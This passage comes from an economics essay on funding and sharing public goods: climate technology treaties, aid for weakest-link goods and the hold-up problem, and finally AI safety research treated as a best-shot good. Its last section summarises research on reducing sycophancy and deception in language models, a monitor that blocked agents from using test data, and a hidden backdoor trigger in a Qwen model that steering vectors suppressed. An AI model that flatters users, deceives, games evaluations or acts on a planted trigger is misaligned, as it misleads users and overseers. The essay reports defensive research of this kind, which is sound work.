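When M* is 120, each country's share of the research would be 12, more than the 9 it could gain, so there is no voluntary equilibrium with research. This is the first of Hoel and de Zeeuw's two cases, and the result resembles Barrett's. A coalition of seven countries would lose by developing the technology, while a coalition of eight would gain only slightly, so the stable coalition has eight members.

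In the second case, M* is at most N(N − 1), which is 90 for ten countries, and countries can fall back on the voluntary equilibrium if a treaty fails. When M* is 50, a treaty with nine members gives each of them a gain of 4.29. If one left, the other eight could gain only 3 each by keeping a treaty, so they would dissolve it, and every country would gain 4 in the voluntary equilibrium. Each member therefore prefers to stay. The tenth country gains 9 without contributing, so it has no reason to join.

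The treaty cuts research from 50 to 21. Without it, countries must spend enough on research to make adoption attractive to a country that cares only about itself. If they can bind each other to adopt, they can accept a higher adoption cost and spend less on research. The voluntary equilibrium has more research than would be ideal if everyone kept an agreement, but the extra research may be worthwhile if nobody can enforce one.

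When M* is 4, countries do too little research without a treaty. Four units of research are enough to get every country to adopt, and no country would pay for more by itself, although a lower adoption cost would benefit all ten. The treaty's members do 6 units, which lowers the adoption cost to 0.67, and the country outside the treaty adopts too. The treaty improves little on the voluntary outcome because universal adoption already provides most of the possible gain.

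Hoel and de Zeeuw's results depend on countries staying in the treaty after the research is finished. When M* is 50, each member pays 2.36 to adopt but gains only 1 from its own adoption, so it would then prefer to leave. Hoel and de Zeeuw therefore assume that membership is binding. If it were not, the treaty could fail at the adoption stage even though its members had paid for the research.

The results also depend on what countries expect to happen without a treaty. In Hoel and de Zeeuw's example, with twenty countries and M* at 225, the largest stable treaty has 16 members and an average gain of 10. It can be that large because a member that leaves makes the treaty collapse and has to accept the voluntary outcome, worth 7.75. If countries expected no research without a treaty, only ten would join, and the average gain would be 5.26, less than they would get from the voluntary outcome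 with no treaty.

Under the joint game's strict minimum, a treaty among nine of ten countries would be worthless if the tenth refused to adopt. But countries would need much less research to make adoption attractive. If the other nine adopted, the tenth would decide whether everyone got the full benefit of 10 or nothing, so it would adopt at any cost below 10. In Hoel and de Zeeuw's model, the tenth country decides only whether the benefit is 10 or 9, so research has to bring the cost down to 1.

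### Research that changes the adoption game

In *Getting to Zero*, Barrett combines research with increasing returns to adoption, so the cost of switching to a clean technology falls with total research and with each additional country that switches. He argues that investing in research can be worthwhile both to save countries money and to change the game they play at the adoption stage.

Suppose again that there are ten countries and that each adoption gives every country a benefit of 1. Suppose also that a country's cost of adopting falls by 0.1 for each other country that adopts. The next table shows what happens as research reduces the cost of being the only adopter.

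| Cost of adopting alone | Cost if all nine others adopt | Others who must adopt before it pays | Adoption game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1.60 | It never pays | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.10 | 1.20 | It never pays | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.75 | 0.85 | 8 | Coordination game |
| 1.35 | 0.45 | 4 | Coordination game |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | Everyone adopts |

If research cuts the cost of adopting alone from 2.50 to 2.10, countries that act separately still refuse. The research has no strategic value, although it would save money for any country that adopted for other reasons. A cut to 1.75 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which universal adoption is an equilibrium. A further cut to 1.35 lowers the tipping point from eight other adopters to four. At 0.95, a country would adopt even if no others did, which is the result the countries in Hoel and de Zeeuw's model aim for.

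Lowering the tipping point makes adoption safer, even though universal adoption was already possible. A country that has no idea what the others will do might treat every number of other adopters from zero to nine as equally likely. It would expect 4.5 other adopters on average, and an adoption cost of 1.30 in the third row of the table and 0.90 in the fourth, so it would adopt only in the fourth. Barrett likewise finds that switching is the safer choice as well as the better one when the tipping point is low enough.

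Barrett gives a condition for when countries need to fund the research together. Let R be the cost of the research that changes the game, and g each country's gain if everyone then switches, compared with what it would get without the research. Countries need joint funding if

R/N < g < R

The first inequality means that each country gains more than its equal share of the research cost. The second means that no country would pay the full cost alone. Suppose the research cuts the cost of adopting alone from 2.50 to 1.75. If everyone then adopts, each country gains 10 − 0.85 = 9.15, so joint funding is necessary if the research costs between 9.15 and 91.5. If it cost 50, each country would pay 5 and have a net gain of 4.15. If it cost 8, any country could profitably pay for it alone, and the ten would face the volunteer's dilemma.

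In the joint game, no country would pay for a discovery in this range of costs. Barrett proposes that countries pool the money, which works only if they will coordinate on adoption once the research is done. He assumes they will, but notes that switching is very costly for a country if few others follow.

### When expectations decide

Narita and Wagner question whether countries can coordinate so easily. They keep Barrett's increasing returns but let adoption take time, so countries have to act before they know what others will do later. The increasing returns that make universal adoption sustainable also make each country's payoff depend on its guesses about what the others will do.

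In a simple model, frontrunner countries can adopt in the first period and followers cannot adopt until the second. No country can reverse an adoption. Suppose there are four frontrunners and six followers, and each adopter's cost per period is 1.55 minus 0.1 for each other adopter. If all four frontrunners adopt in the first period, each pays 1.25 and gets a benefit of 1 from its own adoption, so it loses 0.25. If all six followers then adopt, each frontrunner's cost falls to 0.65 and it gains 0.35 in the second period. If no followers adopt, each frontrunner loses another 0.25.

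Without discounting, a frontrunner that must decide now needs to be at least 83 per cent sure that the followers will adopt. The followers also have their own coordination problem. A follower that joined the four frontrunners alone would pay 1.15, so it refuses unless at least two other followers adopt. Even if the frontrunners adopt, all six followers adopting and all six refusing are both equilibria.

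Narita and Wagner then let every country adopt or abandon the technology at any time, for a switching cost that rises with the number of countries switching at once. They justify this by pointing out that firms that install new equipment have limited capacity. In some conditions, the starting number of adopters decides the result. If it is above the tipping point, everyone eventually adopts, and if it is below, everyone eventually gives up. In other conditions, the same starting point can lead to either outcome, depending on what countries expect. This happens when

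δ² < 4c/F

where δ is the rate at which countries discount the future, c is the running cost per period for a lone adopter, and F is what each country would pay to switch if all of them switched in one period.

Expectations therefore matter more when countries are patient, switching is cheap and returns increase strongly with adoption. At a discount rate of 5 per cent per period, F would have to be at least 1,600 times c for the starting number of adopters to decide the outcome in every case. It is hard to think of a technology with such costs, so in this model expectations should usually matter, at least when adoption starts near the tipping point. Further from it, the starting number may still decide the outcome.

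Narita and Wagner recommend long-term targets, such as limiting global warming to 2°C, even if they are not binding, because they could persuade countries that others will eventually adopt. They also suggest that policymakers might prefer a technology that is costly to switch to or from, even if it is less efficient, because the countries that adopt it first would find it hard to go back, which would reassure those that follow.

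Barrett was much more sceptical of targets in 2008. A 1988 conference in Toronto had called for a 20 per cent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but emissions rose by 32 per cent through 2004. He argued that a collective goal helps only if countries can enforce the actions needed to meet it. The two positions are easier to reconcile if they describe different games. A target can help countries choose between two equilibria, as Narita and Wagner propose. In 1988, however, most countries would have lost by cutting emissions even if the others had done so, so expecting others to cut would not have made it worthwhile for them to do the same.

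### Newer work on research and treaties

In all the models so far, every country can use the research equally. Rubio (2015), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, assumes that treaty members share their research fully, while outsiders benefit from only part of it. A treaty that includes every country can then be stable and bring large gains if climate damage is serious enough and not too much research leaks to outsiders.

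For example, suppose a clean technology needs one unit of research and there are ten countries. If all ten join the treaty, each does 0.1 units. If one leaves and only a fifth of research spills over between members and non-members, the country that left has to do 0.83 units itself. Research costs rise with the square of effort in Rubio's model, so it would pay about 69 times as much as before. It could keep polluting instead, but Rubio finds that it would still lose by leaving if the damage from pollution is severe enough.

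Rubio's treaty is stable because members can partly withhold what they discover. Withholding it would be self-defeating under a strict minimum, as in the joint game. According to Rubio, a later model by Hoel and de Zeeuw with unequal countries has an equilibrium in which treaty members do the research and outsiders adopt the result, which is closer to what a two-stage good requires. In that case, a treaty can achieve a lot with few members.

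A breakthrough may also be uncertain. In *Non-Cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology*, Jaakkola and van der Ploeg make its probability depend on how much countries invest. Because the benefits of research spill across borders, countries can free ride on each other's research as well as on each other's emission cuts.

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) surveys models in which countries repeatedly invest in green technology and choose their emissions. In Harstad's main model, each country invests in its own equipment, such as windmills, rather than in a discovery that all can use. The model is therefore more relevant to how ready each country is to adopt than to who makes the discovery.

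Harstad argues that the prospect of a treaty can discourage green investment. A country that has already built windmills can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others can press it to accept a tighter limit. Countries foresee this and invest less beforehand. If green investment matters enough, a series of short agreements can leave everyone worse off than having no agreement. Longer agreements reduce the problem because countries have time to invest after the limits are set.

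The same problem can make staying out of a treaty less attractive. If some countries refuse to join, the members may sign only a short agreement in the hope that more will join the next one. Short agreements lower investment, which hurts every country, including those that stayed out. A country may therefore join to avoid a short agreement, and the treaty can grow larger than it otherwise would.

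Harstad also explains why countries may need to invest too much or too little to sustain an agreement that no outsider can enforce. If they are most tempted to break their emission limits, extra green equipment helps, because a country with plenty of clean energy gains less from burning fossil fuels. If they are most tempted to skimp on investment, the best agreement may hold investment down, because countries comply for fear that the others will return to high emissions, and countries with a lot of clean energy would have little reason to do so. Countries in Hoel and de Zeeuw's model can also invest too much or too little, but the reason there is how cheap adoption must become before a country will adopt on its own.

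The evidence does not show which of these effects matter most. Rubio reports that some numerical studies find that adding technology to a climate agreement, or replacing the agreement with one on technology, increases membership, while others are more pessimistic. Theorists also disagree about whether research done before negotiations makes countries more or less willing to join. Harstad counts only two global climate agreements, Kyoto and Paris, so there are few real treaties to test the models against.

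## When rich actors pay

A treaty divides costs among its members, but a single rich actor may also find it worthwhile to pay for a discovery alone or to pay a laggard to adopt one. Unequal wealth can therefore help with both discovery and adoption.

### Paying for the discovery alone

In the example of the two neighbours, each one's satisfaction is the income she keeps multiplied by the level of the shared good. If only the larger gift counts and their incomes are equal, each wants the other to give. Suppose instead that one has 20 and the other has 4. The rich neighbour does best by giving 10, for a satisfaction of 10 × 10 = 100. If she gave nothing, she would get at most 20 × 4 = 80, even if the poor neighbour gave all 4. The rich neighbour therefore pays, and the two don't have to agree on who gives. With these preferences, there is no equilibrium in which the poor neighbour pays once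 the rich one's income is more than twice the poor one's.

Jayaraman and Kanbur conclude in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (1999) that a self-interested donor in this position should do the research itself and give the other country no money. If the rich neighbour handed over 2, she would give 9 to the shared good instead of 10, and her satisfaction would fall to 81. Scott Barrett gives a real example in his chapter of *Infectious Disease* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention often investigates unusual outbreaks that need expert attention, presumably because the United States would rather pay for the investigation than go without it.

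A rich actor still gives only as much as serves its own interest. Here it gives 10, but a gift of 12 would be best for the two neighbours together. Arce and Sandler therefore see a different role for aid with best-shot goods, which is to help the best supplier produce enough for everyone.

The rich actor also chooses what to look for, so its wealth makes a discovery more likely only if it wants that discovery. Michael Kremer, in another chapter of *Infectious Disease*, reports that 13 of the 1,233 drugs licensed worldwide between 1975 and 1997 were for tropical diseases. Commercial drug firms had developed only four of those 13 specifically for tropical diseases in people.

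### Raising the lowest contribution

If the smaller gift determines the level of the shared good, the poor neighbour gives 2 of her income of 4, and the rich one matches her and keeps 18. The rich neighbour's satisfaction is then 36, and the poor one's is 4. If the rich neighbour first gives the poor one 4 in cash, their incomes are 16 and 8, and each gives 4 to the shared good. Their satisfactions rise to 48 and 16.

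Jayaraman and Kanbur's condition for such a gift is easy to see here. The poor neighbour spends half of any extra income on the shared good. To raise the level by one unit, the rich neighbour must give her 2 and add 1 to her own contribution, so the unit costs 3. In general, if the recipient spends a share s of extra income on the good, one more unit costs the donor

1 + 1/s

At incomes of 20 and 4, the rich neighbour would give up 9 units of income per unit of a small rise in the level of the good, but the rise costs her only 3, so she helps. At 16 and 8 she would give up exactly 3, so she stops. If a recipient spent only a tenth of its extra income on the good, a donor would have to pay 11 per unit.

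Simon Vicary analysed these payments in 1990. According to a survey by the economist Nakagawa, Vicary imagined a fund through which the people who want more of a weakest-link good pay whoever wants it least. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, quote his remark that such gifts can "involve no altruism on the part of donors". Vicary also found that redistributing income beforehand does not change the final outcome, which is called a neutrality result. If the neighbours had started with 18 and 6, the rich one would have given 2 instead of 4, and they would still have ended with 16 and 8.

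Vicary assumed that people reach the best equilibrium available to them once they have the money. But people who can afford to contribute may still doubt that others will, as in the Texas experiment.

The case for giving is weaker under rules milder than the strict minimum, because a rich actor's own contribution can make up for part of what a poorer one lacks. Nakagawa sets out an example by Richard Cornes in which the level of the public good is the square root of the product of two neighbours' contributions. The richer neighbour gains by giving the other money only if her income is more than three times as large, compared with twice under the strict minimum. With incomes of 20 and 4, her best gift is 2, which raises her satisfaction only from 39.8 to 41.6.

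### Money or gifts in kind

A donor can also do the work itself, by building a stretch of the neighbour's dyke or sending its own doctors. Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, compared such gifts in kind with money. According to Nakagawa and to Arce and Sandler, they found that the choice depends mainly on cost. A donor that can do the work more cheaply than the recipient should give in kind, and other donors may do better to send money. During the 1995 Ebola outbreak in Zaire, a few countries sent medical staff and the rest sent cash.

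The choice can still matter if costs are equal. Lei and colleagues give formulas for a version of the game, and the next table applies them to the neighbours.

| Incomes | Best gift for the donor | Level | Rich neighbour's satisfaction | Poor neighbour's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 6 | None | 3 | 45 | 9 |
| 18 and 6 | 2 in money | 4 | 48 | 16 |
| 18 and 6 | 2 in kind | 4 | 48 | 16 |
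| 20 and 4 | None | 2 | 36 | 4 |
| 20 and 4 | 4 in money | 4 | 48 | 16 |
| 20 and 4 | 5 in kind | 5 | 50 | 20 |

With incomes of 18 and 6, the poor neighbour responds to a gift of 2 units of finished dyke by cutting her own work from 3 units to 2, so the gift has the same effect as cash. With incomes of 20 and 4, the rich neighbour builds all 5 units. The poor neighbour would like to cut back further, but she is already building nothing. If she received 5 in cash instead, she would spend only 4.5 of her total income of 9 on the dyke.

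Vicary and Sandler found that when both sides are equally efficient, money can instead leave both better off than gifts in kind. In a companion article on a game where the actors move in turn, Sandler and Vicary (2001) found that gifts in kind can occur even when both sides have the same costs. The theory therefore supports a clear choice between money and gifts in kind only when one side is plainly better at the work.

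Lei and colleagues tested the choice with 140 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, who played 30 rounds in fixed pairs. Each round, a pair received 10 francs (an experimental currency), divided either 6.25 to 3.75 or 8.25 to 1.75. The partners first chose how much to give each other, then how much of the remainder to keep and how much to contribute to the shared good. In some sessions the gifts were money that the recipient could spend freely, and in others they were added directly to the recipient's contribution. The researchers chose the payoffs so that both kinds of gift should have raised the shared good to a level of 3.

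The next table gives averages for the last 20 rounds. Every group had the option of giving, so the figures without gifts are the best equilibrium that the payoffs allowed.

| | Incomes of 6.25 and 3.75 | Incomes of 8.25 and 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Level without gifts, at best | 2 | 1 |
| Level with gifts of money | 2.42 | 2.46 |
| Level with gifts in kind | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| Rich partner's earnings without gifts, at best | 25 | 19 |
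| Rich partner's earnings with gifts of money | 23.5 | 23.8 |
| Rich partner's earnings with gifts in kind | 22.1 | 25.7 |

Gifts of money worked better than gifts in kind when the partners' incomes were fairly close, but worse when their incomes were far apart. Donors gave nearly the same amount either way, so the difference came from what happened after the gift. When incomes were close, both partners had to contribute to the poor partner's side, and gifts in kind led to more mismatched contributions. When incomes were far apart, the gift covered almost everything on that side, and recipients of money spent about a third of a franc more on themselves than recipients of gifts in kind.

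The earnings also suggest that giving benefits the rich partner only when the gap is large. With a small gap, perfect coordination could raise the rich partner's earnings only from 25 to 27 francs, and actual donors earned less than 25. With a large gap, giving could add up to 8 francs, and donors got most of that gain despite their mistakes.

When other students could choose either kind of gift, rich partners gave in kind 212 times out of 279 with the small gap and 264 times out of 298 with the large one. With the small gap, this was usually the worse choice. Lei and colleagues suspect that donors liked controlling how recipients used the gift. But donors in the experiment could not attach conditions to money. A real donor that can pay on proof of adoption has less need for that control.

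### Why the promise must come before the research

In the five-actor example, suppose E's adoption cost is again 6 and the discovery cost is 20. E gains only 4 from the method, so it refuses to adopt it, and nobody does the research. Now suppose that A, before starting work, promises E 3 in return for adopting.

- A gets 30 − 6 − 20 − 3 = 1.
- E gets 4 − 6 + 3 = 1.

B and C gain 14 each and D gains 4, for a total of 34, although A and E made the agreement without them.

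If A does the research first and negotiates later, the outcome is much worse. By the time they negotiate, A has spent 20 that it cannot recover. Adoption is now worth 24 to A and would cost E a net 2, so the two have 22 to divide. If they split it equally, E demands a payment of 13 and each receives 11. A foresees that it would spend 20 to receive 11, so it never starts the research.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. One side must spend money before the two have agreed on terms, and the other can then claim much of the return. E causes the problem here because its adoption is essential, even though it has the least to gain from the method. A large AI company that wants to pay a smaller one to use a safety method would face the same problem if the two had not agreed on a price before the method was ready.

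A's promise is not enough if E can ask for more later. Either E must also bind itself to accept the 3, or A must be able to convincingly refuse any higher demand. If E believes the refusal, it takes the 3, since a gain of 1 is better than nothing.

Under the agreement, A must also be at least 95 per cent sure of full adoption before spending 20 on research, because success is worth only 21 to it after the payment to E and its own adoption cost. This assumes that A pays E only once everyone adopts. With E's adoption cost at 3 and no payment, A needed to be only 83 per cent sure.

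### Sharing the bill

If the discovery costs 25, A cannot pay for everything, because it would lose 4 after covering its own adoption and the 3 for E. No other actor can either, although the group would gain 29 in total. Contributions of 3 each from B and C would more than cover A's loss.

| Actor | Gain if A pays alone | Gain if B and C give A 3 each |
|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 11 |
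| C | 14 | 11 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 1 |

B and C will be tempted to give less. A needs only 4 to break even, so if C gives 3, B could cut its gift to 1 and A would still do the research. A can prevent this by announcing that it will start only if it receives 6 and will otherwise return the money. Then, if C gives 3 and B gives less than 3, B loses its whole gain of 11.

B and C may still disagree over who pays. B would gain 8 if it paid the whole 6 and 14 if C did, so they face the volunteer's dilemma again, over a smaller amount. Arce and Sandler point out that the rule for producing a good can differ from the rule for financing it. One actor may do all the research, but its funding is the sum of what donors give, so donors can free ride on each other.

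Kanbur and Sandler warn that one donor's gift may replace another's instead of adding to it. They favour a common pool, in which donors jointly finance a recipient's own programme. A pool reduces duplication, but it still needs something like A's condition to make each contribution matter.

### Paying for research or for results

Kremer distinguishes "push" programmes, such as research grants, which fund work whether or not it succeeds, from "pull" programmes, which pay only for results. In an advance purchase commitment, a sponsor promises to buy a product at a set price if somebody develops it. For a malaria vaccine, Kremer suggested guaranteeing $20 each for the first 200 million people immunised. Developing countries or other donors would pay $2 of this, and the total would give the developer a market comparable to a commercial drug's.

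Grants are less effective because researchers know more than funders about their own effort and prospects. Suppose E's adoption cost is 3, the discovery costs 20, and the research has a 50 per cent chance of success. A would gain 24 from success, so its expected benefit is only 12 and it needs help. A sponsor could give it a grant of 20 or promise it 16 on success. Suppose A privately knows that the chance is only 10 per cent. With the grant, A still has reason to try because it risks none of its own money. With the promised reward, it expects 0.1 × (24 + 16) = 4 from research costing 20, so it doesn't try. A smaller grant would also discourage unpromising attempts, because A would have to pay the rest.

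A different weakness of rewards is that the sponsor must describe the result in advance. This is feasible for a vaccine, which a regulator can test, but much harder for basic research, where the most useful finding may be one nobody thought to specify. Kremer therefore recommends grants for early research and purchase commitments for later development.

A purchase commitment also deals with a form of hold-up. Once a firm has paid for its research, every country wants to buy the vaccine for little more than it costs to manufacture. Firms expect this and invest less. The sponsor's promise protects the discoverer from its customers, whereas in the five-actor example A needs protection from E.

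If E's adoption cost is 6, it refuses to adopt, so a research grant or a reward for discovery doesn't help. If a sponsor instead promised E 3 for adopting, A would gain 4 by paying the research cost of 20 itself, so the sponsor's 3 would be enough to get the research done. But when the discovery costs 30 and E's adoption cost is 3, paying E achieves nothing, because the obstacle is A, which would lose 6 by paying for the research.

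Kremer's commitment can help with both stages, because the developer earns money only as people receive the vaccine and the sponsor pays most of the price. Requiring users to contribute also tests whether they want the product, but the contribution must be small because a charge can make a laggard refuse, as with A's licence fee. A purchase commitment alone does not provide the clinics and staff that a poor country needs to deliver a vaccine.

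Barrett doubts that governments can make such promises believable, and notes that paying for the commitment is itself a public good on which they can free ride. Kremer replies to the first point that courts have enforced similar promises, and that a sponsor can set clear rules and appoint independent judges. That is a good answer for a legally binding contract, but it leaves open which governments would pay. Kremer thought only a few private foundations could afford a large commitment alone.

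### When rich countries gain from disease control abroad

Barrett's account of disease control shows that paying for others is not always in a rich country's interest. If a disease exists in only one country and everyone elsewhere is susceptible, controlling it there protects them all. If a disease is common everywhere, a little more control in one country changes almost nothing for the rest. The United States also benefits little from slightly more measles control in a poor country, because it has vaccinated enough people to prevent imported cases from starting an epidemic.

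Eradication is different because it allows every country to stop vaccinating. The smallpox campaign cost $298 million, including $98 million from international donors. The United States alone then saved about $150 million a year, more than the entire international contribution. India gained even more, about $722 million a year, mainly by avoiding infections. Using a discount rate of 3 per cent, Barrett puts the total benefit at 159 times the total cost.

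In Barrett's eradication model, the last country with a disease may still lack a reason to eliminate it. Rich countries can then gain by paying it to do so, just as A gains by paying E. But they were slow to pay for smallpox eradication, perhaps because each preferred that others pay. The gains were also spread so widely that no strong domestic group pressed for the money.

The polio campaign tried to solve this by calculating a fair share for each donor. Of 22 traditional donor countries, seven gave at least their share, nine gave much less and six gave nothing. Large private gifts, including more than $500 million from Rotary International, covered part of the gap.

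Rich countries also had less to gain from eradicating polio than from eradicating smallpox. The live oral vaccine used in poor countries occasionally reverts to a form that causes disease, so many rich countries planned to keep vaccinating even after the wild virus was gone. Eradicating polio would therefore have saved them much less than they saved when smallpox vaccination ended.

Rich actors also have a reason to subsidize malaria drugs. If patients in one country take an artemisinin drug alone instead of in combination with others, resistant parasites may develop there and spread worldwide. Barrett supports subsidies that make the combination at least as cheap as the single drug, at an estimated cost of $300 million to $500 million a year. The effective treatment already exists, so the money would go directly towards adoption.

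### Exaggeration, displacement and refusal

An actor that knows laggards get paid has a reason to pretend to be one. E might claim that adoption costs it 6 when it really costs 3. Paying may still make sense for A. If A promises 3, it gains 1 whichever figure is true. If it promises nothing, it gains 4 when the cost is 3 but loses 20 when the cost is 6. A should therefore refuse to pay only if it is at least 87.5 per cent sure that E is exaggerating. Gifts in kind can reduce the temptation to exaggerate, because help with installing a method is worth less to an actor that needs little help. The problem is more serious if B, C and D also claim high costs, because A can spare only 4 in total.

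Recipients may also use aid to replace their own spending. In the neighbours' example with incomes of 18 and 6, a gift of 2 raises the level by only 1. Arce and Sandler see this as a reason to doubt that aid will do much for weakest-link goods. The table of gifts shows that the problem disappears when the recipient has no spending left to cut. Making payment conditional on full adoption also avoids it, but the donor must be willing to withhold the money. Jayaraman and Kanbur mention the "Samaritan's dilemma", in which a donor that cares about the recipient cannot bring itself to do so. A purely self-interested donor has a similar problem if the recipient's failure would also harm the donor.

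Some actors refuse because they gain by refusing, for instance by taking customers from rivals that adopt a costly method. If refusal is worth an extra 10 to E, E must be paid 12 to adopt, and A can afford only 4. When the discovery costs 20, A, B, C and D together could pay up to 36, so a pooled payment could still succeed. If E required more than 36, the group would be better off without adoption. Paying E 12 would also reward it for being able to endanger the others, and might encourage another actor to seek the same position.

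Money may have no effect if an actor refuses for reasons other than cost. In 2003 the government of Kano, a state in northern Nigeria, declined to join a national polio vaccination campaign after Muslim leaders claimed that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and sterility drugs. The European Union then withdrew its funding for the campaign throughout Nigeria because it believed the money would be wasted. Nine countries that had been free of polio imported it from Nigeria that year. Kano already had access to an effective vaccine that others were ready to pay for, so more money would not have answered its objection.

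## Frontier AI at the discovery stage

Before paying for AI safety research, a government or a rich company should ask whether one good result would serve everybody. The question matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time, which only a few companies build. Much of the safety research on these models concerns alignment, which means making a system do what people intend, without harmful side effects and under human control.

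*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies all three of Hirshleifer's rules to AI safety. They suggest that formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) could be a best-shot good, because everyone could use a fundamental advance once somebody made it. Basic safety and monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI look more like a weakest-link good, and shared standards for assessing models look more like a summation good. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test these classifications.

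Safety research is a best-shot good only if four conditions hold:

- One successful result is enough.
- Others can copy it cheaply.
- It works on models that other developers have built.
- Its owner lets others use it.

### A remedy for sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user, even when the user is wrong. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce sycophancy and nine other failures, such as deception. The agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8.

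Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes and posted the scores for the others to see. A monitor rejected any method that used the test data or copied the answers of a stronger model.

For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique that Wei and colleagues published in 2023. According to Anthropic, the agents got cleaner training examples by using activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes.

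The agents found the remedy, but they started from other people's published work. Chen belonged to Anthropic's fellows programme, so the company presumably paid most of the cost. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, or at most $960 for five agents over 48 hours, excluding staff, processors and tests. Anyone can use the search system, because its code is public. The agents improved a small model from Alibaba, one of Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

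In this case one company paid and even its rivals can benefit, much as the best-shot model assumes. It is less clear from this case whether one result is enough.

### Is one result enough?

The agents needed a different method for each failure, and the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, so other researchers can still contribute after the first success. Fixing one failure can also make another worse. When Chen and colleagues turned to a much more capable model, they had an agent work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them.

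A deeper discovery might address many failures at once. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, contrasts small improvements to established techniques with attempts to rethink how to build AI. His example of the first is developers' years of refinements to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The second includes attempts to build systems that are safe by design or come with formal guarantees.

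One such attempt is Scientist AI, a project of the non-profit LawZero. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible. If a design like this worked and were as useful as ordinary models, one success might be enough for everybody. This is still a hope for future research, whereas the sycophancy remedy already exists as a partial result.

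### Copying a method and moving it to another model

A discovery is easy to copy when it consists of instructions. Before each training run, the agents had to write a short paper giving the method's objective, data and settings. A second monitor rejected papers that left out anything a reader would need to reproduce the run. Blomquist and colleagues make the general point that safety knowledge doesn't run out when others use it, unlike the computing power and specialists needed to produce it.

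A method that is easy to copy may still fail on a different model. Chen and colleagues found that their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had trained. The search succeeded on models from several developers, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. But the agents tuned each method to one target model, so this success is better evidence that the search works across models than that any single method does.

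Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe more direct evidence. In one experiment, a hidden trigger made a small Qwen model misbehave. Researchers stopped almost all of the misbehaviour with a steering vector, a pattern that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They then translated the vector for a larger Qwen model and for one of Meta's Llama models. In both, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100 per cent to less than 5 per cent. This experiment and a similar one cost less than $80 in computing.

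Upadhyay and colleagues, who work for the AI company Martian, conclude that methods found on small models carry over reliably to frontier ones. That conclusion is too strong, because the steering experiments they describe go no higher than models with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far below the frontier. Translating a vector also requires access to the internals of both models, so two laboratories that keep their models secret could not do it unless one opened its model to the other.

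They propose requiring each frontier laboratory to release a small "analog" of its largest model, with between 0.5 and 5 per cent as many parameters. They estimate the cost at about $93,000 for a model with 8 billion parameters. Outsiders could then look for methods on a model closely related to the largest one. More people could make discoveries, but the laboratory would still have to test whether the results worked on the full model.

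### Why an owner might keep a method back

Anthropic has given away several of its safety tools. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human work. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also offers Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to test other models for bad behaviour. Blomquist and colleagues note that open publication has long been normal in the field and expect even restricted knowledge to spread eventually.

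But some safety discoveries also make a model more useful, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". A better understanding of what happens inside a model (interpretability) could help people supervise it and build a more powerful one. Blomquist and colleagues list alignment research and reliability improvements among the work that is hard to separate from capabilities. Testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate.

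This entanglement makes a laboratory more willing to pay for research but less willing to share the results. Trout gives the example of hallucination, where a model presents made-up claims as fact. A firm that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so firms have good reason to work on it and to keep the solution secret. Actor B in the joint game likewise did better by keeping its private lead than by sharing the method. A method for guarding against a rare catastrophe brings little such advantage, so a laboratory loses less by publishing it but also has less reason to look for it.

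Governments face a similar choice when the other user is a geopolitical rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

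AI safety methods will not always be easy to separate from secrets. Bucknall and colleagues worry that cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information or give someone a chance to plant a hidden flaw. For example, a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain information that a government wants to keep secret, even though Blomquist and colleagues count testing protocols as separable from capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues think that shared protocols and ways of verifying what others do with AI are more promising areas for cooperation.

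### Benefits that go to others

Spillovers, in economics, are the benefits that research brings to people who did not pay for it. Trout argues that they leave exploratory safety research undersupplied because such research also has large upfront costs, which someone must pay before anyone knows whether it will work. In the example of the five laboratories, each gains 10 from a method, so none would pay alone for one that cost 12 to find, whether or not it would then be shared freely.

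Trout expects the shortage to be worst for research on rare catastrophes. Competition pushes firms to fix everyday errors because customers notice them, but customers can't easily tell which firm has made a disaster less likely. He cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer respondents said it should be prioritised "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included unfair or biased decisions. He also points out that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems.

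The economic argument is stronger than this evidence. The survey measured opinions about priorities, not spending, and one team can close while other safety work grows. But the argument's basic point, that a laboratory counts only its own share of the benefit, does not depend on this evidence.

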